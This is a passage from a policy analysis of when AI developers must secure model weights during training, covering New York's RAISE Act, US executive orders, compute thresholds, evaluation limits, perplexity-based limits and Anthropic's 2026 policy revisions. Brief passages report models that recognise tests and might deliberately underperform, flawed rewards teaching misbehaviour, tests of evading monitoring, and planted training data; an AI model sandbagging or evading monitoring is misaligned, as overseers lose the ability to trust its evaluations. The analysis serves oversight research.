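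The version of New York's **RAISE Act** that the legislature passed in June 2025 resembled SB 1047 in substance. Before deploying a large model, a developer had to have a written protocol with reasonable protections against unauthorised access, "including by sophisticated actors", and safeguards against unreasonable risks of critical harm. The developer could not deploy a model that posed such a risk. The bill set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

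However, its deadline was later than SB 1047's. "Deploying" included the developer's own use of the model but not training or evaluation, so Heron's developer would have had until 15 July, and the alarming test on 24 May would not by itself have triggered any requirement.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed RAISE in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, which it did in early 2026. The amended law follows SB 53. It applies to developers with revenue above $500 million and requires them to publish and follow a framework that covers the security of unreleased weights. It no longer bans deploying unreasonably risky models, and its maximum fines are $1 million and $3 million. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with California's usual 15 days, and gave oversight to a new office in its financial regulator. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

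The amended RAISE Act covers model weights before deployment, which the original did not clearly do, but it no longer sets even a loose standard for how well a developer must protect them.

### Washington in 2026

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which encourages developers to let the government and certain critical infrastructure operators use advanced models 30 days before release. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that earlier drafts set the period at 90 days.

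Officials will use a classified benchmark of advanced cyber abilities to decide which models the order covers, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*. For Heron, a 30-day period would begin on 2 October, more than four months after the alarming test.

The order has no rule for security during training. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, its section on advanced models concerns "Secure Frontier Model Deployment" and preserves developers' freedom to release models. Giving the government early access to models may even create a new risk if officials receive copies of the weights and guard them less well than the developer does. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists the handling of weights among the questions the order left open. In November 2026, the administration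 was still refusing to release information about the AI testing framework, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

On 29 September, Trump and leading AI companies signed a further set of voluntary commitments, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later.

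These deadlines do not specify how secure the weights must be or when during training that security is required. The standards for internal controls could specify both. Auditors could also check whether a developer has met its own deadline, which outsiders had no way to do for Anthropic and Claude Opus 4 in 2025. But auditors need a standard to check against, and the commitments remain voluntary.

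Congress has not passed a law requiring developers to secure model weights during training. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to join a federal testing programme before deployment, but it would not require them to protect the weights.

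The AI Kill Switch Act, also before Congress, is named for a different remedy, a way to shut models down. This may help contain a misbehaving model, but a developer cannot switch off a stolen copy on someone else's machines.

The table shows what each measure would have meant for Heron, assuming its developer is a large American company that also sells in Europe.

| Measure | Main trigger | Security or disclosure | When the duty would start for Heron | Status in December 2026 |
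|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Planned or actual run above 10^26 operations; 10^23 for biological data | Disclosure | Before 1 March | Revoked January 2025 |
| SB 1047 | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million | Reasonable security | Before 1 March | Vetoed September 2024 |
| Export rule | 10^26 operations, closed weights | Detailed security conditions | 31 March, only for weights sent abroad | Never enforced; rescinded November 2026 |
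| EU AI Act and code | Presumption above 10^25 operations | Security against attackers the developer specifies | 1 March, in stages | In force; fines possible since August 2026 |
| SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations; main duties above $500 million revenue | Disclosure, and following the published framework | From the start of training | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE, as first passed | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million | Reasonable security | 15 July | Replaced by amendments |
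| RAISE, as amended | Much the same as SB 53 | Disclosure, and following the published framework | From the start of training | Takes effect January 2027 |
| Executive Order 14409 | Classified test of cyber abilities | Neither; voluntary early access | 2 October | In effect, voluntary |
| White House accord | Company signed | Teams, audits and internal controls | No date tied to training | Voluntary; standards due January 2027 |

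### Why lawmakers count operations

Most of these measures use a compute threshold, while the companies' own policies mostly use capability thresholds. The main reason is that lawmakers who want security in place before training need a trigger that a developer can check by then. A developer knows the planned size of a training run before it knows what the model can do.

It is also easier to prove that a model has crossed a compute threshold than a capability threshold. An official can estimate compute from the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran, then check the estimate against cloud bills or electricity use. For a capability threshold, the state would have to argue about tests that the developer designed and ran, often using evidence that only the developer holds. A developer could delay its own duty by testing badly. A vague threshold can work in a voluntary policy because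 the company decides what it means, but a company facing a large fine can fairly ask for a clear one.

A compute threshold also exempts small developers without making them prove that they qualify. A university laboratory that trains a model with 10^22 operations knows it is outside SB 53. Under a pure capability threshold, it might have to run expensive tests to find out whether the law applied.

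The main argument against compute thresholds is that compute is a loose measure of danger and becomes less accurate over time. If the compute needed to train a given model kept halving every eight months, the rate that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite, a model that needed 10^26 operations when Executive Order 14110 was issued in October 2023 would need about 4 × 10^24 in December 2026, 38 months later. It would fall below all the American thresholds set at 10^26 and the EU's presumption at 10^25.

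Developers can also use distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, to give the small model some of the large one's abilities with little computation of its own. New York's original bill covered some models distilled from larger ones. Lawmakers also have to decide whether to count the computation used for fine-tuning, abandoned runs and generating training data. A developer close to the threshold would have an incentive to choose the counting method that keeps its model below it.

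A compute threshold is too broad as well as too narrow. A run of 10^26 operations may produce a model that is no more dangerous than one anyone can download. It is therefore unclear whether lawmakers should raise or lower the threshold. They should lower it as training methods improve if they want to catch every model that could help build a weapon, but raise it as better models become public if they care only about models that would give a thief something new. The export rule and the European code make the threshold less broad by exempting models weaker than published ones, but neither exemption helps catch a dangerous model that is trained with less compute than the threshold and kept private.

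For weight security, compute is best used to determine which developers must prepare and start testing, while the model's abilities should determine how strong the protection must be. SB 1047 and the European code roughly follow this approach, using compute to bring a model under the rules before or early in training and then basing the required security on risk.

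## Telling during training which threshold applies

A rule that ties security to a model's abilities only works if the developer can tell what those abilities are while the model is still training, which no developer can do reliably. Tests on a checkpoint usually understate what the finished model will be able to do, and the most informative tests take so long that training has moved on before the results are in. Developers and lawmakers therefore also rely on cruder signals, some of which trigger strong security requirements for models that turn out to be harmless, while others trigger them too late.

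### Why a dangerous checkpoint can look harmless

A model partway through pretraining has learned only to continue text. If a tester asks it how to grow a virus, it may produce more exam-style questions instead of an answer. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body of leading AI developers, warns that a benchmark may reveal little about an early-stage model before fine-tuning. The developer can fine-tune a copy of the checkpoint for the test, but that takes time and leaves one more copy of the weights to protect.

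Pass-or-fail scoring can also hide steady progress, so that a model's score seems to rise suddenly. Suppose a task has ten steps, and a checkpoint gets each step right half the time. It will complete the task about once in a thousand attempts, so testers will probably record a score of zero. If further training raises the success rate to 80% per step, the model will complete the task 11% of the time, and at 95% per step, 60% of the time.

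Small tests add to the problem. If a checkpoint fails all 30 attempts at a task, its true success rate could still be almost 10%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, an attacker who can recognise a right answer would have about a 63% chance of getting one within ten attempts.

Testers call this technique best-of-N. It is a basic form of elicitation, which means using prompting, tools and fine-tuning to bring out the most a model can do. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques such as best-of-N and chain-of-thought prompting, which gets the model to write out its reasoning before it answers. Anthropic thought the omission was unlikely to have made it badly underestimate its models. But someone who steals the weights has no testing deadline and can use techniques invented after the developer ran its tests.

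Post-training can improve a model far more than better prompting can. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, compares three OpenAI models on pretraining loss, which is lower the better a model predicts text. It also compares them on Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The models were almost equal after pretraining, with losses of about 0.904 for GPT-4o and o1 and 0.902 for o3, but their index scores were 127, 142.5 and 149. The 22-point rise from GPT-4o to o3 is larger than the rise from Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, to the best model Anthropic had in-house that November.

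Thorough tests are also slow. The Frontier Model Forum contrasts automated benchmarks, which are quick but shallow, with studies in which experts probe a model or novices attempt part of a realistic attack with and without its help. These studies give better evidence but take longer. Anthropic's policy allowed about a month for a full assessment. Suppose the developer of Heron, the imaginary model from earlier sections, had started one on the 26 April checkpoint, when pretraining was 62% complete. The results would have arrived on 26 May, when it was 96% complete.

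Some models can now recognise when they are being tested. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who expects models to become more aware of when they are in an evaluation or in training. When Anthropic audited the behaviour of four of its recent models, the most capable, Fable 5.2, was also the most aware of being tested. A model that detects a test of dangerous abilities could deliberately underperform, and the testers might accept its poor score as accurate.

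Nearly all of these errors make a model look weaker than it is. The main exception is contamination, where test questions leak into the training data and the model memorises the answers.

### Predicting the finished model

Developers can predict a large model's loss quite well by measuring loss in small models and extending the curve, because loss falls fairly smoothly as computation grows. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Forecasts of a particular ability, such as planning a cyberattack, are much less reliable, because a pass-or-fail score can jump suddenly while loss falls smoothly.

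Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimated how much such forecasts miss by leaving out later improvements. The November 2026 experiment used 19 reasoning models with published weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026 and ranging from 8 billion to a trillion weights. Ivanov measured how well each one's underlying pretrained model predicted text and code written after its training data ended. Ivanov then fitted a linear formula that predicts the finished model's score on the Epoch index from that measurement and the release date.

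The formula accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. Among models with equally good pretraining, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about half of that pace (52%, with an interval of 35% to 75%) did not depend on better pretraining.

A stored checkpoint that a developer correctly judges harmless can become dangerous later, because a thief can apply next year's post-training to this year's weights. Suppose a checkpoint is five points short of a dangerous level with the best post-training now available. At Ivanov's central rate, it would reach that level in just under nine months without more pretraining. The confidence interval gives a range of about seven months to just over a year.

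Ivanov was unsure whether the trend would hold for the leading closed models, and the trend changed more when the analysis used only one developer's models. The trend also excludes the original switch to reasoning models. The rise from GPT-4o to o3 took about a year and was roughly three times Ivanov's annual figure, though on a slightly different index. Both indices measure general ability, so neither directly measures how much a model could help someone build a weapon.

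### The grey zone between low risk and high risk

Anthropic conceded in its 2024 review that its tests in one area were not explicitly designed to establish the sixfold safety buffer in its policy. Its staff had instead relied on observation and rough estimates. Anthropic considered the risk minimal while models' abilities improved fairly smoothly, but warned that it might need numerical predictions later.

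In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6, a finished model, had not reached the threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher. But it said that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgment than it would like. To avoid relying on those judgments alone, it had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

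This barely changed how the weights were protected, because Anthropic's Opus models already had the ASL-3 security the threshold required. The same uncertainty would have been much more expensive at a threshold that required protection against states.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) describes a "grey zone" in which a company can no longer make a good case that the risk is low, but cannot yet convince most people that it is high. Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and later led Anthropic's rewrite of its own, gives the example of the company's decision to switch on ASL-3 protections in May 2025. More than nine months later, despite considerable effort, including a well-funded randomised trial, Anthropic still lacked compelling evidence that the risk had been high.

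Security can therefore be due on two very different dates. Requiring it once the developer can no longer show that the risk is low means that some harmless models will get expensive protection. Waiting until someone proves that the risk is high may leave the weights poorly protected for most of a year or longer. Karnofsky took the grey zone as a reason not to promise a unilateral pause. It is a weaker reason to delay security, because the developer will need that security soon anyway if its models keep improving.

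### What developers use instead of certainty

Developers and lawmakers have tried several ways to decide which threshold applies before the evidence is complete. With any of them, a harmless model may get strong security, or a dangerous model may get it too late.

| Signal | How it causes a false alarm | How it causes a late alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Safety buffer below the threshold | Progress stalls before the threshold | Progress speeds up, so the margin lasts less time than planned |
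| Unresolved threshold counts as passed | Tests are too easy to separate safe models from dangerous ones | Poor elicitation makes a dangerous model look safe |
| Forecast before the run | The new model improves less than expected | The model gains an ability that nobody forecast |
| Compute threshold | A large run produces an ordinary model | An efficient run produces a dangerous model below the threshold |
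| Comparison with an earlier model | The earlier model had strong security only as a precaution | Testers underestimated the earlier model |

**Treating an unresolved threshold as passed** mostly produces false alarms, by design. Anthropic's experience suggests that it may take a long time to learn whether an alarm was false. As models reach the top scores on more tests, developers will be less able to rule out that a model has passed a threshold, and the rule will in effect require strong security for every leading model. That would be simple to administer, but the rule would not help with an early checkpoint that looks safe only because nobody has fine-tuned it.

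**A forecast before the run** is the only ability-based signal that can give a developer months to prepare, but it can overestimate or underestimate what the model will be able to do. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. A forecast can justify starting to build security, but it is a poor basis for deciding that a model doesn't need it.

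Compute thresholds are increasingly likely to miss dangerous models. California and New York use a threshold of 10^26 operations to define the models their laws cover. According to 机器之心, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year had used fewer operations than that, in many cases far fewer. Some of these were among the most capable models in the world. Kaplan added that a developer might in future stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 operations in a single run. Since June 2026, Anthropic has called for a threshold of 10^25, which would catch more of these models but also more harmless ones.

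**Comparison with an earlier model** takes little effort and works well for weaker models. If a new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks than one the developer has already judged safe, the Frontier Model Forum treats that as evidence that the new model is safe too. But the comparison cannot show that a model is safe if it is better than all its predecessors, and such models are the most likely to cross a threshold. Small improvements can also add up unnoticed, since five successive gains of 15% double the original ability. Anthropic's policy partly avoided this by comparing each model with the last one that was fully tested.

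Comparing a raw checkpoint with a finished predecessor will understate the new model's capabilities, so the developer can give the checkpoint some quick post-training first or compare it with one saved at the same stage of the predecessor's training run.

### How large a safety buffer has to be

A developer can calculate the size of a buffer from how long its security takes to build and how fast its models improve. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR (November 2026) found, mostly from software tasks, that models' "time horizons" were doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

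If ability doubles every *d* months and security takes *b* months to build, work on it must start when ability reaches 2^(−*b*/*d*) of the threshold. With *d* = 3.6, that is about a tenth of the threshold if *b* = 12 and about a third if *b* = 6. The right-hand column of the table shows the result if progress were half as fast.

| Time from starting work to working security | Start at this fraction of the threshold | If progress were half as fast |
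|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1/3.2 | 1/1.8 |
| 12 months | 1/10 | 1/3.2 |
| 12 months, plus up to a month's wait for the next test and a month of testing | 1/15 | 1/3.8 |
| 60 months | 1/100,000 | 1/320 |

Suppose the threshold is a time horizon of 100 hours. A developer that needs a year to secure its weights must start when its models can handle ten-hour tasks. METR found that public models had already reached time horizons of up to 27 hours. If the trend continues, models will go from 27 to 100 hours in less than seven months, roughly half the time RAND thought its urgent measures would take.

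Some security takes five years to build, such as the defences RAND describes against the most capable states. By this calculation, the developer would have had to start building it when its models could handle tasks lasting about three and a half seconds. No test result is a sensible trigger for work that slow, so the developer has to start it based on a forecast.

All of this assumes that METR's measure of task length tracks the danger in question. It is probably a fair guide to automated AI research and some kinds of cyberattack, both of which are largely software work. It is a much weaker guide to biological weapons, where a lack of laboratory skills or materials may hold an attacker back however well the model writes code.

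The trend also describes the best models over time, while a single training run takes a model from nothing to its full ability in months. Heron's entire pretraining lasted 90 days, which is shorter than a 12-month buffer, so the warning has to come from an earlier model.

Progress can also speed up after a developer has set its buffer. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on the Epoch index rose 90% faster after April 2024 than in the two years before. At that pace, a buffer meant to last 12 months would have lasted a little over six. A developer can recalculate the buffer whenever the trend changes, but if construction is already under way, the developer may have no time left to recover.

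At METR's rate, ability on this measure would have grown almost sixfold during the nine months in which Anthropic could not settle the ASL-3 question, which gives a rough idea of how wide the grey zone is.

### Perplexity as a signal during pretraining

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI proposed a measure that developers can take throughout pretraining. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity and use it in shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, the short piece of text that a model predicts at each step. For a test text of *N* tokens,

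log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × the sum of ln *p* over all the tokens,

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. This is the same quantity as pretraining loss. If the model gives every correct token a probability of one half, its log-perplexity is ln 2, or about 0.69, and its perplexity is 2.

Pachocki published log-perplexities for OpenAI's models on a fixed sample of the company's code. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.761, and an unreleased model from November scored 0.732. He expected major new abilities to appear at around 0.68 to 0.7, but he did not know what they would be and thought developers might not be testing for them. He proposed "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would promise not to cross each limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Constantin (2026)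 reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for agreed limits of this kind a week later, with safeguards before each step up.

The proposal is about the pace of AI development, but a security rule could use the same measure. For example, a developer might have to reach SL3 before log-perplexity falls below a certain value. Perplexity takes little compute to calculate, needs no clever prompting and has no top score that models soon reach. A developer can check it at every checkpoint and extend the curve to estimate when the model will cross the limit. Deliberate underperformance is also probably harder on this measure than on an ordinary test, because the model only has to predict text.

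The recent pace of progress would leave little time to act on the warning. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the newer rate, OpenAI would go from 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months, compared with almost a year and a half at the older rate.

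Suppose a developer needs 12 months to build its security and must finish before log-perplexity reaches 0.70. If it planned using the older rate, it would start work at 0.722, but at the newer rate it would then have about seven weeks. To get the full 12 months at the newer rate, it would have to start at 0.856, which OpenAI passed long ago.

The newer rate may not last. It is based on the few models OpenAI has released since February 2026, and Don't Worry About the Vase notes that OpenAI used little test data. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of the curve was partly an artefact of how OpenAI measured it.

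Comparisons between companies also need an adjustment. Davidmanheim pointed out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose one model divides a passage into 1,300 tokens with a log-perplexity of 0.75 per token, for a total of 975. A second model that predicts the passage equally well but divides it into 1,950 tokens has a log-perplexity of only 0.50 per token. Dividing the total by something that doesn't depend on the model, such as the number of characters, removes this difference. Several OpenAI employees replied that such an adjustment would not be hard, and Ivanov's experiment used one.

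### Kaplan's reply, and the problem of post-training

Kaplan responded on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. He welcomed the idea of shared measures but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The most serious for weight security is that it does not capture the effects of reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, at 0.876 against 0.902, but scored 12 points lower on Anthropic's index. A limit set at a loss of 0.89 would therefore have applied to GPT-4.5 but not to o3, the stronger model.

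Models can improve for years while their loss barely changes. Don't Worry About the Vase observed that the perplexity of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, apart from a dip for GPT-4.5, so nearly all the progress in between came from post-training and the switch to reasoning models. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.5. Anthropic prepared ASL-3 protections for the successor to Claude 3.7 Sonnet because of that model's results on tests related to biological weapons. A trigger based on loss alone would not have prompted those preparations.

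The second drawback Kaplan raised is that developers could easily make their perplexity look worse than it is. According to 机器之心, he listed several methods, such as changing how quickly the learning rate falls at the end of a run, or training partly for a goal other than predicting the next token. These methods don't necessarily weaken the finished model, and customers don't pay for low perplexity. But a developer that wanted a lower score on a capability index would have to sell a worse product or lie.

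*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example of gaming: a model that never writes the letter Z has infinite perplexity on ordinary text, but could still be extremely capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover thought competent auditors would catch such a crude trick, but might struggle to tell whether a developer had changed its training goal to evade the limit or for good technical reasons. Developers would have less reason to cheat if crossing the limit meant paying for security instead of halting progress, but they would still be tempted if the security were expensive enough to slow research.

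The remaining drawback is that a limit on pretraining could lead developers to use more reinforcement learning on smaller models. Kaplan thinks this might be more dangerous, because flawed rewards can teach a model to misbehave. He cited an automated audit of four Claude models in which misbehaviour scores fell from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest. This is weak evidence, as Kaplan partly acknowledged, because the largest model was also the most likely to notice that it was being tested. The argument applies mainly to limits that stop pretraining, since a rule that only requires better security would give developers less reason to change their training in this way.

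A limit on pretraining could also raise the value of a developer's secrets. In summarising Anthropic's reply, Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that companies could use the delay to find better training methods. Larsen and colleagues warned that these methods would pile up unused and that someone could steal them. They still supported a limit on perplexity to slow AI development, though they preferred other proposals. If Ivanov's estimate holds for the leading companies, such a limit could cut the speed of progress by about half at most.

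Kaplan's alternative keeps loss as an early warning and adds later measurements, including capability scores after post-training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI is speeding up AI research. For weight security, this suggests requiring protection when perplexity is low, without ever treating high perplexity as grounds for an exemption.

Both companies have also agreed to let outside evaluators test unreleased models with access similar to that of employees. Anthropic's best model in November 2026 was unreleased and scored 186.3 on the company's index, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, the best Claude model the public could use. Kaplan also endorsed an idea from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that a developer should wait some days after training a new model before using it for AI research. The wait would give testers time with the finished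 model, but its weights would already need protecting.

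## The cost of early security and Anthropic's 2026 withdrawal of its pause rule

A developer that cannot tell which threshold applies could put every large training run under the strictest security. Security against criminals is manageable, since Anthropic has put it in place and still makes some of the best models. But security against the most capable states might slow a company's research so much that it amounts to a pause. That concern was a large part of the case for withdrawing Anthropic's pause rule in February 2026.

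### What early security costs

In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic expected the ASL-3 Security Standard to need "roughly 5-10% of employees", counting people whose work is closely related to security, but gave no dollar figure. Suppose a developer has 3,000 employees who each cost $500,000 a year (both figures are invented). It would need 150 to 300 people, at $75 million to $150 million a year. The extra cost would be somewhat lower, because any company of that size needs a security team anyway. By comparison, the computing for Heron, the imaginary model from earlier sections, would cost $417 million at $2 per chip-hour.

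Limits on access take time away from research. Under its October 2024 plan for ASL-3, Anthropic would require approval for access to the weights, give researchers tools that work without such access, and cut off any laptop that missed a critical update until someone patched it. The plan contains no estimate of how much time researchers would lose. If 500 researchers each lost 20 minutes a day, that would equal the work of about 21 full-time employees.

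Security staff can also spend their time on the wrong thing. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky writes that the ASL-3 effort focused on a few measures, especially limits on outbound bandwidth. He thinks those limits were a reasonable bet, but worries that Anthropic neglected duller improvements that would have protected it against many kinds of attack. He is no longer sure that protecting weights is the best use of a security team.

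The costs are of a different order at SL5, RAND's level for withstanding the most capable states. In 2024, in a passage that Karnofsky quotes, RAND called SL5 "currently not possible" and thought it would probably require help from national security agencies. The draft SL5 standard of March 2026 is an attempt to change that. Thiergart and colleagues wrote it for a non-profit task force that includes security engineers from leading AI developers. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. The draft lists what they would have to start early:

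- a network for development, training and internal use that has no outside connection, with further isolated "enclaves" inside it for the machines that handle the weights
- buildings that follow parts of the American intelligence agencies' standard for rooms holding secrets, including radio shielding and entrances that admit one person at a time
- chips that protect the weights even if an attacker controls the computer around them or tampers with the chip itself
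- five grades of staff vetting, with the highest grade required for anyone who enters the protected areas unescorted
- a holding area where software and people check all incoming data for content that someone planted to corrupt a model.

Some of this security is not yet for sale. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, rely on the host computer's processor for part of their protection, and chip makers generally don't promise that their chips will withstand physical attacks. Nobody has a reliable way to detect planted data. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help.

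The draft's overview doesn't estimate the cost of any of these measures, but it shows how they would change daily work. Only tested and signed code may run inside an enclave, so a researcher who changes a training script has to get it approved before trying it on the weights. Large transfers between buildings have to use encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that distant sites might still share a reinforcement learning run by exchanging updates this way once a day, though ordinary training synchronises its machines far more often.

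A pause would probably cost more than all the staff. On the assumptions used earlier, Heron's run keeps about 96,000 chips busy for 90 days, at $4.6 million a day. Leaving them idle would cost the developer $139 million for one month and about $840 million for six, twice the cost of the run. These are upper limits, because the developer could use the chips to serve customers or to train weaker models. The developer would also fall behind its rivals, which is harder to recover from than the financial loss. If AI time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the rate METR found, rivals' models could handle tasks about three times as long by the end of a six-month pause.

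### Why a duty during training costs more than one at release

Under a release trigger, a developer mainly has to secure the systems that run the finished model for customers, where few employees need access to the weights. A training-time trigger also covers the machines that many researchers use every day to train, fine-tune and study unfinished models. Requiring approval for all code is a serious nuisance for researchers who rewrite their code every day, though only a minor one for a team that runs a finished model.

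Missing the deadline is also more disruptive when security is required during training. If Heron's security is late under a release trigger, the developer postpones the launch and loses sales, but its researchers can still use Heron internally and start work on a successor. Under a training-time trigger, the training run stops, along with everything that depends on it.

The security also has to work sooner. For Heron, a duty that starts with training begins 245 days earlier than one that starts at release, which adds about $50 million to $100 million at the invented staff costs above. But a developer pays this only once, because after Heron it will have dangerous models on its machines all the time and will need the security staff under either rule.

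At SL5 the comparison may even reverse. A developer can train a model and use it internally on a network with no outside connection, but can't sell access over the internet that way. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* said that a company that kept its weights off internet-connected data centres would have to close its consumer product and lose 99% of its income. The figure is rhetorical, but the commenter is right that a developer might train a model at SL5 and then have no way to sell it.

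### What version 3.0 removed and what it kept

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer contains the promise to pause training when security falls short of what a model requires. Anthropic explained that the overall risk depends on every developer. If one paused while others trained and released models with weak protection, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the paused developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen.

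The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" is now in the second category. Anthropic recommends it for models that could help a well-resourced team develop new kinds of biological or chemical weapons, and for models that could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large research teams. It would adjust the level to the strongest attackers outside any credible safety agreement, so two countries that had both joined such an agreement would not have to guard against theft by each other.

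For automated research, the industry recommendation also covers malicious insiders with the highest access, including the chief executive. Nine months earlier, by contrast, Anthropic had excluded everyone with access to the weights from the threats its ASL-3 standard covered.

Anthropic's plans are more modest. It promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. For models that could automate research, it promises "moonshot" projects to find new defences against the best-resourced attackers, and logs of all its important development work. It sets out these goals in a public roadmap, describes them as "not hard commitments", and grades its own progress.

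Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. Both concern "highly capable" models, which version 3.0 defines as models that can compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise | Does it promise to delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
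| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | To match or exceed the competitors' overall reduction in risk | Yes, until it does |
| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar cost | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

The most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless, is missing from the table. In that case Anthropic neither has a clear lead nor faces only careful rivals, so it has made no promise to delay. Karnofsky thinks both the benefits and the drawbacks of these commitments are small.

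Heron would not qualify for a delay either, because the danger it poses involves weapons rather than AI research. If its developer followed version 3.0, the alarming test on 24 May would only require the developer to keep its existing protections.

In place of the pause rule, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining how dangerous its models are and why it thinks the benefits justify continuing. The reports cover some models that only its own staff use. If Anthropic finds that such a model poses significantly more risk than its public ones, it must publish a discussion of that risk within 30 days. Staff at Heron's developer start using the model on 15 July, so if the developer reached that conclusion the same day, the public would hear by 14 August under this rule. That is about 11 weeks before the release on 1 November, but disclosure doesn't protect the weights.

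### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026 without restoring the pause commitment. In version 3.1, in April, it made explicit that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. In version 3.4, it wrote that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer, even where the policy doesn't require it. Anthropic said it had also launched its moonshot security projects by April and replaced the goal of launching them with more detailed goals.

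Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and the Trust must approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 narrowed the threshold for new kinds of weapons. A model now reaches it only if it can stand in for one of the few hundred specialists whom a weapons programme would otherwise have to recruit.

Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, revised the threshold for automated research, which determines when Anthropic recommends SL4 and when it might have to delay. A model now reaches the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at up to five times their cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that probably include automation. The second test would not be met if AI tools only made up for a slowdown elsewhere and progress continued at its usual pace, however much of the work the tools did.

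A less visible change matters more for theft. In version 3.0, the 30-day duty to report on a model in internal use applied to all the dangers in the policy, including weapons. In version 3.4, it applies only to misaligned models and automated research. The narrower duty makes sense if the concern is what Anthropic's staff might do with the model, but it does not account for theft. Heron's developer would no longer have to report anything by 14 August.

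Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has sections on unreleased models and on weight security. On 2 December, Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as the current policy.

### Karnofsky's argument against a lone pause

Karnofsky had pushed for the rewrite since February 2025. He begins his argument in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* by saying that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that within two years their models would cross the thresholds at which the old policy was expected to require protection against state-backed attackers. He saw no plausible way to build that protection in time, so the company would have to pause, potentially for years, or put security so far ahead of everything else that the effect would be much the same.

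The dates support his claim, at least for the strongest attackers. Suppose Anthropic crossed the threshold in February 2028. RAND thought defences against the most capable states might take five years to build, so a company that started in February 2026 would finish in early 2031 and would have to pause for three years. If it finished at the end of 2029, the SL5 task force's target, the pause would still last 22 months.

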